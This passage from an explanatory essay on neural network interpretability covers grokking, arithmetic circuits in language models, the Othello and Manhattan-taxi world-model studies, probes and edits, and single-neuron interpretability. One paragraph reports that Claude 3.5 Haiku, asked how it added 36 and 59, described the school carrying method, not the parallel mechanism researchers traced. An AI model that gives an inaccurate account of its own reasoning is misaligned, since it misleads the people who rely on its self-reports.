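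The researchers confirmed this account by erasing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they erased any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they erased everything else. The rest of the output was therefore making the network's predictions slightly worse.

They also used the five frequencies to follow the network's training. Until about pass 1,400, the network did not use them and only stored its examples. From then until about pass 9,400, erasing them did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums. The circular method was gradually taking over, though the network's loss on new sums barely changed. The sudden improvement on new sums came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its stored answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step.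 The circular method needs smaller weights than the stored answers do, so weight decay favours it.

It was therefore fair to say after 1,000 passes that this network only matched stored examples, but false after 14,000, even though the architecture, data and objective had not changed.

A procedure can also be present but go unnoticed. Dennett points out that the bars in his grid become almost impossible to spot if someone rewrites the dots as hexadecimal digits. Similarly, networks trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly inside when researchers analysed them with tools that had worked for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the disorder came from the tools. The network turns multiplication into addition using exponents, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a dial of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A mathematical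 transform suited to multiplication reveals a clean algorithm in the network's weights.

The task alone does not determine which procedure a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same modular sums. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), when a model learns ordinary addition from scratch, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether circular structure appears.

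### When grokking occurs

Weight decay has a large effect on grokking, and more of it isn't always better. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, on addition modulo 97.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average time to grok, relative to a decay of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 6.0 |
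| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 20.8 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

A network with too little weight decay keeps its stored answers. Too much pressure toward small weights stops the useful structure from forming, according to work summarised in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026). For the range in between, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so halving either one doubles the time. Networks trained across an 84-by-90 grid of settings followed this rule.

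Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in a simpler mathematical model, under stated conditions, delayed generalisation occurs with no weight decay. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a particular family of networks, while the second shows that delayed generalisation without weight decay is possible.

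Whether a model groks also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising examples and learning the rule. They measured how long models of various sizes took to learn modular division, and how long the same models took to memorise an equal amount of random answers, which follow no rule. Small models memorise slowly, so those with enough weights to learn division at all found the rule first and generalised with no delay, even when they had room to store every example. Larger models memorised first and grokked later. The model size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, though with a systematic offset.

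Their fitted curves also predicted that above a dial of about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the delay disappears if the network gets enough data. So a network can learn a rule without grokking, and the absence of a sudden jump is no evidence that it has only stored its examples.

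### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from whatever sums appear in their training text, and what they learn is less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They had the models answer short problems such as 226 − 68 without showing any working, and traced which parts of the network produced the answer.

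In the 8-billion-weight model, about 200 neurons (single computing units) in each of 16 layers were enough to explain most of its accuracy. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical condition. One is highly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in some interval. Each neuron has a small effect, and the model answers 158 because their combined effect raises the score of 158 the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

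An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applies to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if every problem draws on several types at once. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics that should have applied than problems it got right, but together those heuristics contributed less to the correct answer.

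The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised sums. They concede that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, drawing on the kinds of rule that people recognise. They also concede that the models they studied read a number like 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model works along two paths at the same time. One produces an approximate sum, near 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the method the researchers had traced.

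The last-digit rule is also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Stored text can't explain that result, because the replacement came from a different sum and still produced the last digit that arithmetic requires.

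Follow-up work has found similar parts in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track a sum's last digit, its tens digit, or its remainder when divided by numbers such as 2.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same family of models answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It doesn't use a 12-hour dial like the one above, even though its activations for the months form a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14.

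The same 28 neurons in one layer add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They represent the sum on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. Many of the model's mistakes come after the addition. In 63% of the tests on month questions it had answered wrongly, the copied activations still contained the correct sum. For twenty months after October, for example, the model had correctly computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

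These findings make the contrast between heuristics and algorithms less sharp. A neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic on its own, but combined with neurons that respond to the last digit and the approximate size, it becomes part of a method that can identify one number exactly. For example, an answer between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 can only be 158, 168 or 178, and the remainder when divided by 3 distinguishes them. IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, describes research that treats the periodic parts as one "Clock" algorithm in which numbers lie along a helix. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued in 2024, about an earlier study of periodic features, that such features are only part of the mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, interprets the evidence as several interacting mechanisms to which people attach a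 single label, which seems the safest description for now.

Training data probably explain much of the difference between the small networks and the large ones. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication that builds an explicit representation of the carried digit if the numbers are suitably formatted. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the heuristics findings, because those concern large models whose training data never required them to carry systematically.

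### From "it only matches patterns" to "it can't do anything new"

The usual argument for a limit on what networks can do has four premises, which people rarely spell out:

1. Everything a network can do comes from patterns in its training data.
2. Using a pattern means matching the input to stored pieces of that data.
3. A system that matches stored pieces can only return those pieces or rearrange them.
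4. A rearrangement of old pieces is never anything new.

The claim that a network's abilities come from patterns is close to true if "pattern" means any regularity, as it does for Dennett, although architecture and rewards also play a part. But addition is also a pattern in this sense, and using it doesn't require a stored copy of each sum. The modular addition network answered thousands of sums that were not in its training data. The argument that a network which learns patterns must rely on stored templates works only if "pattern" changes meaning partway through, from any regularity to a stored template.

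The claim about rearrangement has a similar fault. It implies that human mathematicians have never produced anything new, since every proof rearranges familiar symbols by familiar rules of inference.

The best-known slogan for the argument, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper instead discusses the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in unfiltered web text, and readers who mistake fluent output for communication. Its central claim is about meaning and is not a theorem about which strings of symbols a model can produce.

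Mathematical results from 2026 bear directly on the conclusion that networks can't do anything new. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades mathematicians had widely believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, which the conjecture had ruled out. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, mentions a further counterexample that mathematicians then built mostly by themselves, but with direct inspiration from the model's.

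In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. Fortune (2026) reports that the result had been checked by the next morning. In an essay that month, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

Then, in October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, read the proof the same night. In messages that her husband published (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*), she wrote that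 it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which was neither of the two codes an expert would have expected.

A system that repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have done badly on some of these problems. The clearest case is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, but in November OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4.

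These results refute the argument's conclusion, so at least one of its premises must be false, but they don't show which one. A finished proof doesn't record the computation that produced it, and thousands of narrow heuristics, applied over many attempts with a checker to reject failures, might produce a proof that no expert expected. Moshkovitz also complains in the messages about irrelevant citations and earlier work mentioned without explaining why it applies, which sounds more like a parrot than the construction does. A list of solved problems also doesn't show how many others the same model failed to solve.

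The proofs don't settle the point about meaning either. When a model from Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Aaronson (2026) used the old slogan as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, though many readers missed it. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs by their form alone, so a system with no access to meaning could in principle write a valid proof. But the proof makes it very hard to believe that the model stitches text together haphazardly.

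### The best case for rules of thumb

The view that networks work by applying long lists of rules of thumb is stronger without the claim that they produce nothing new. Mims presents this view in *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, drawing on the work of Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Keyon Vafa of Harvard. Mims also suggests that AI performance may be levelling off, a guess that is now out of date, but the rest of the case has held up better.

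A heuristic such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" lowers the loss a little by itself, so the model can learn it through gradient descent without any of the others. A carrying procedure presumably helps much less until most of its parts are in place. Nikankin and colleagues followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, from early in its training and saw its heuristics build up gradually, with no sign that they replaced a different method. Enough heuristics of this kind will cover nearly all ordinary problems, including many that never appeared in the training data. On those problems, the model's answers are then indistinguishable from those of a general method.

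The difference should show when conditions change. Vafa's team trained a model on millions of driving directions in Manhattan, and it gave usable routes 99% of the time. When they closed 1% of the streets, its performance fell sharply, whereas a driver with a good map would have taken a detour. The view could also explain why models need so many weights and so much data, since a long list of special cases takes more of both than a compact rule.

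This account offers an explanation of how a network can be very capable and still fail in odd places, and anyone who relies on a model outside familiar conditions should take it seriously. Its weak point is the word "list", which suggests a separate entry for each situation. Llama uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and Claude uses its last-digit rule in both sums and citations. The rule that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 is also exact, not a rule of thumb, and schoolchildren memorise it too. Exact rules with a reliable way to combine them form an algorithm, so the dispute is partly about how reliably a network combines its rules, which can differ between tasks.

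The evidence also comes mostly from answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. Current models can write out hundreds of steps before they answer, as a person does with pencil and paper, and a long chain of simple steps can carry out a procedure that no single step contains. Newer research may help to connect the simple steps to the larger procedure. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), the linguist Tom McCoy compares the way large models handle symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, which looks like dots from close up and a picture from further away. But none of the arithmetic experiments traced a model while it was writing a proof, so the claim that the proofs of 2026 came from rules of thumb is an extrapolation from sums with two or three digits.

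## Represent, know, have a concept: what can be said of a network's insides

The network that adds on a circle has an angle among its activations, and it seems natural to say that the angle represents a number. People similarly say that a larger model represents the streets of a city, knows the rules of a game or has the concept of a cat. These are claims about a network's activations, so its answers alone don't prove or refute them.

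### What it takes to represent something

A car's fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in the tank. The needle moves with the fuel level, so it carries information about that level, and the driver uses it to decide when to fill up. The needle can also be wrong. If the float in the tank sticks, the gauge shows "full" while the tank runs dry, and the driver doesn't stop for fuel.

The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but nothing in the tree depends on their number, so an extra ring would not make the tree behave as if it were older. It is enough to say that the rings are correlated with age, without saying that they represent it.

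The same three conditions apply to a network. An internal state represents a fact if it carries information about the fact, if the network uses that information to produce its output, and if the state can be wrong, in which case the output suits a situation other than the real one. Without the last two conditions, "represents" means little more than "correlates with". The philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives a similar definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). On his definition, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions.

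### Probes and edits

Researchers usually train a probe to test whether a network's activations carry some piece of information. They run the network on many inputs, record its activations and label each record with the true value of the property they are looking for. They then train a small classifier, the probe, on some of the records and test it on the rest.

A probe can succeed even if the network's later layers don't use the information it finds. The probe may even have computed the property itself. Suppose a network's activations contain copies of the two inputs from the XOR example, x₁ and x₂, but the network never combines them. A probe with two relu units can compute their product from the copies and get it right every time. A linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum of the activations, can't do this, so its success is better evidence that the network computed the property.

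To test for use, researchers have to change the activations. If a linear probe associates the direction *d* with a certain value of the property, they can replace the activations x with

x′ = x + α*d*

where the number α sets the size of the change. They then let the network finish its computation. If the network uses the information, its output should change to fit the new value. An edit of the same size in a random direction shouldn't have that effect.

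### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no description of a board, rows and columns, or colours. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter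 of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been looking up stored games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network's best layer and about 25% on an untrained network's. The comparison with the untrained network matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The linear probes had error rates above 20% on every layer.

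The linear probes failed because they had the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let *m* be +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, which is the XOR rule again, so no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can give it. Nanda and colleagues' linear black-or-white probes were right 75% of the time, while a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%.

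Both teams also edited the activations to change one square in the network's internal board, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
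|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc on a board that no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits that produce unreachable boards give the strongest evidence, because no game in the training data could have shown which moves are legal on them. After an edit, the internal board also no longer matches the actual game, and the network's moves fit the edited board. Othello-GPT's internal board therefore meets all three conditions for a representation.

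The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where its board is complete. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits still worked on those boards, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler methods.

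The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found the board layout in all of them.

### The taxi map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the Manhattan experiment that Mims cites. They turned each taxi trip into a list of its origin, its destination and the compass direction of each turn, then trained three networks to predict the next direction: one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through a city with slightly altered distances, and one on random routes. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and linear probes recovered the taxi's position in more than 90% of cases.

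Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has an internal map of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the seven columns are 1,000 squares high and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random stores nothing about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

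Their own tests look several moves ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, then every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A compression score measures how far the network's predictions respect this. Distinction scores measure whether it tells different places apart, by checking continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. The researchers also forced detours on the networks by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. (They didn't close any streets, as Mims's account of the experiment has it.)

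| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Finally, they took the network trained on random wanderings and reconstructed the map its routes implied. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could produce such a map, they took correct routes, relabelled turns at random at the network's error rate, and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

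Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. Probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy for intersections that were not in their training data.

The network uses this map. In one experiment, the taxi was one turn away from its destination, and the researchers edited the activations to place the taxi at another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network gave the turn that was right for the new position. This happened in only 8% of cases when the edit used a random intersection, and never without an edit.

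Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad routes to how the network stores its position. It encodes 4,516 intersections in 1,600 numbers, so their activation patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. Training rides began about nine moves from the destination, while half of the rides used to reconstruct the map began at least 32 moves away. On a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the real one.

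This case is like the stuck fuel gauge. The network's map is accurate, but its current position is marked in the wrong place, and the turn it makes would suit that place. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe test that overrode up to three quarters of the turns, it raised the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. The wrong position therefore explains much of the trouble, though many detours still failed after the correction. Vafa and colleagues used random relabelling as a control, which ruled out random slips, but the network's errors weren't random.

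The compression score measures something different from what its name suggests. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network's activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes, but the network still failed the compression test on 94 of the pairs. It failed because the continuations led to the kind of long, unfamiliar ride on which it loses track of its location.

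The original verdict still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with at least 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other. These networks do have an internal compass that points towards the destination, which helps them give good directions despite a poor map.

The training data probably explain the difference, because random wanderings cover streets and turns that efficient routes avoid. The random set was also much larger, at 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest ones, but variety seems to matter more than quantity. The set with altered distances had 31 million routes, yet the network trained on it did no better than the one trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games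 did well and a version trained on championship games did badly, although the random set was again far larger.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions at regular intervals (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). The simulated planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

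The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, but its answers were poor. A program that searched for formulas to fit those answers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the right law every time.

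This was one case of a general method they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network on many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the underlying state, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets. They then check whether the network makes similar predictions for situations with the same state. The method measures what the network tends to learn next from a few examples and, despite being called a probe, doesn't examine the activations.

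Predicting an orbit doesn't require forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows the ellipse can predict the next position by continuing the curve. Newton's method needs only the last two positions:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt the time between observations, and GM the strength of the sun's pull. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the planet is at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199), the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

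Liu, Sanborn and colleagues showed in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that context length can determine which description a network encodes. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The longer context also gave more accurate long-range predictions, which is a good reason to expect a network trained purely to predict orbits to use the ellipse.

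Liu and colleagues also examined the network from the 2025 study. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It had learned their arrangement only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't compute distances or their inverse squares. The failure therefore depended partly on how the researchers had presented the data.

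Liu and colleagues used probes but no edits on the new networks, so they showed that the activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses that information in its computation. The scores of 0.9 also show how easily a probe can partly succeed, since the force and the ellipse are mathematically related and a network that encodes one will contain a good deal of information about the other.

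### Why the results are compatible

These studies measure different things, so they can seem to contradict each other if they are all read as testing whether a network "has a world model".

| Test | What the researchers do | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier on the activations | The activations carry the information |
| Edit | Change the activations and observe the output | The network uses the information in the task it trained on |
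| Compression and distinction | Compare the continuations a network accepts after different sequences | The outputs fit a single map or board, at least on the routes or games tested |
| Inductive bias probe | Fine-tune on small new tasks that depend only on the state | New learning builds on the state |

A network can do well on one test of what it represents and badly on another. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 20 million Othello games, then gave it small new tasks that depended only on the board. It scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training learned the same tasks and scored 0.708 and 0.843. So training on Othello gave the network no advantage on either measure, even though probes and edits show that such networks compute the board and use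 it to choose moves.

One likely reason is that next-token training rewards a network for getting the legal moves right. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Beckmann and colleagues found a related grouping inside the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar activation patterns. That network also distinguishes individual intersections, so grouping places by their legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map.

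The word "know" covers all these cases. A person who knows a city can use the knowledge to give directions, draw a map, or judge whether a parade will block the way to the station. A network can have one of these abilities without the others. "Othello-GPT knows the board" is a fair summary of the editing experiments, but it suggests that the network could readily answer other questions about the board, which the fine-tuning results give reason to doubt. A safer description states what information the network uses and for which task.

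### Human concepts and single neurons

Researchers can write down a board or a street map exactly, so these are easy to look for. The claim that networks form human concepts goes further, because it covers things nobody can define so exactly, such as cats, wheels and sarcasm. Freiesleben finds three assumptions behind this claim: that networks work well, that they do so by learning the concepts people use, and that they store each concept in a single unit.

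Freiesleben accepts that networks work well but finds the evidence mixed on whether they learn human concepts. Engineers can reuse most of a trained image network for a new task, so the network must have learned features that are useful beyond its original data. In some experiments, moving a network's activations along a direction that corresponds to a colour changes whether it recognises a fire engine. But classifiers also rely on features that people don't use, such as fine textures, which is why an almost invisible change to a photograph can make them label a panda a gibbon.

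The evidence for single units is weaker. Freiesleben examines an influential study from 2017 that compared the area of an image where a unit was active with the area people had labelled as, say, an aeroplane. The study counted the unit as a detector if the overlap of the two areas, divided by their combined area, exceeded 0.04. If each area covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is 0.042. In one network, up to 37 units qualified as aeroplane detectors. In follow-up work, removing units lowered performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average. By Freiesleben's definition, a unit doesn't represent aeroplanes if removing it hardly affects how well the network recognises them.

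A network might also produce perfect output without containing anything that corresponds to a whole concept. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed that ordinary training can lead to a "fractured entangled representation", in which a network handles one regularity with several unconnected pieces and mixes unrelated regularities together. For example, a network might draw a symmetrical face using one mechanism for both sides or two mechanisms that happen to agree, and the picture would look the same either way. The researchers compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations, and others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network that drew a skull could open and close the mouth, but such changes in its trained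 counterpart mostly distorted the image. Whether large language models are fractured in this sense is an open question.

Work from late 2026 suggests that individual neurons may be easier to interpret than many researchers thought. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misinterpreted it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. Cammarata also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% are in versions with later improvements to the architecture and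 the same size and training data.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Colleagues tested a related claim, that only a few neurons matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, took a model that sends each token to a selection of its parts and kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those parts, which raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to describe.

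In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it raises the score of the name "John", although the things that activate it look like an arbitrary mixture. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

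These findings answer a different question from Freiesleben's. They suggest that most neurons have a function people can describe, but they don't show that each human concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons relate to the fact in some way. Freiesleben's doubts about single units therefore still hold for facts and probably for many concepts, but the broader fear that neurons are a meaningless jumble looks exaggerated.

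The new claims also have critics. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and found that neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

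### How a description steers research

People who expect a network to contain only surface statistics tend to look for shortcuts. They change the conditions in a way that shouldn't matter to a system with real understanding, and count the failures. This is how researchers found networks that identify a dog by its colours, and it is a good way to learn when a network will fail. But counting failures doesn't show what caused them, so this method alone would have missed the map in the taxi network, which performed badly because it lost track of its position.

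Language models provide a similar case. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could answer questions about the person's false belief, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent, which suggests it had memorised the puzzle. Later work found that models made many such errors because they didn't infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt removed many of the errors.

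People who expect a network to have concepts look for units or directions that match human labels. If the first studies of Othello-GPT had used only linear probes for black and white, researchers would have concluded that the network did not properly represent the board, because it represents the pieces as "mine" and "yours". The cat-and-car neuron may have looked incoherent for the same reason, since people's lists of concepts included "cat" and "car" but not "V shape". A search for human labels also can't find the textures that make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben warns of confirmation bias, because people readily see familiar objects in the odd images that researchers generate to find out what activates a neuron.

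The choice of inputs can mislead either group. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people study a network's insides partly to predict its behaviour in untested situations. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail in those situations, as the taxi network's tracking of its own position failed on long rides.

The most useful control is to run the same method on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from the trained taxi network's activations with an R² of 0.988. With random weights, the R² for latitude was 0.534. Only the difference between the two scores can be due to training. If a method finds equally convincing "concepts" in an untrained network, they come from the input, the architecture or the researchers' interpretation.

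Researchers can test a claimed shortcut by trying to repair the ability that is supposedly missing, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they strengthened the position signal. If performance recovers, the information was already there. They can test a claimed concept by writing down a prediction before looking at new examples. If the cat-and-car neuron really detects V shapes, it should respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car, and much less to a cat whose V-shaped outline is hidden.

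## Learning: the technical definition and the comparison with children

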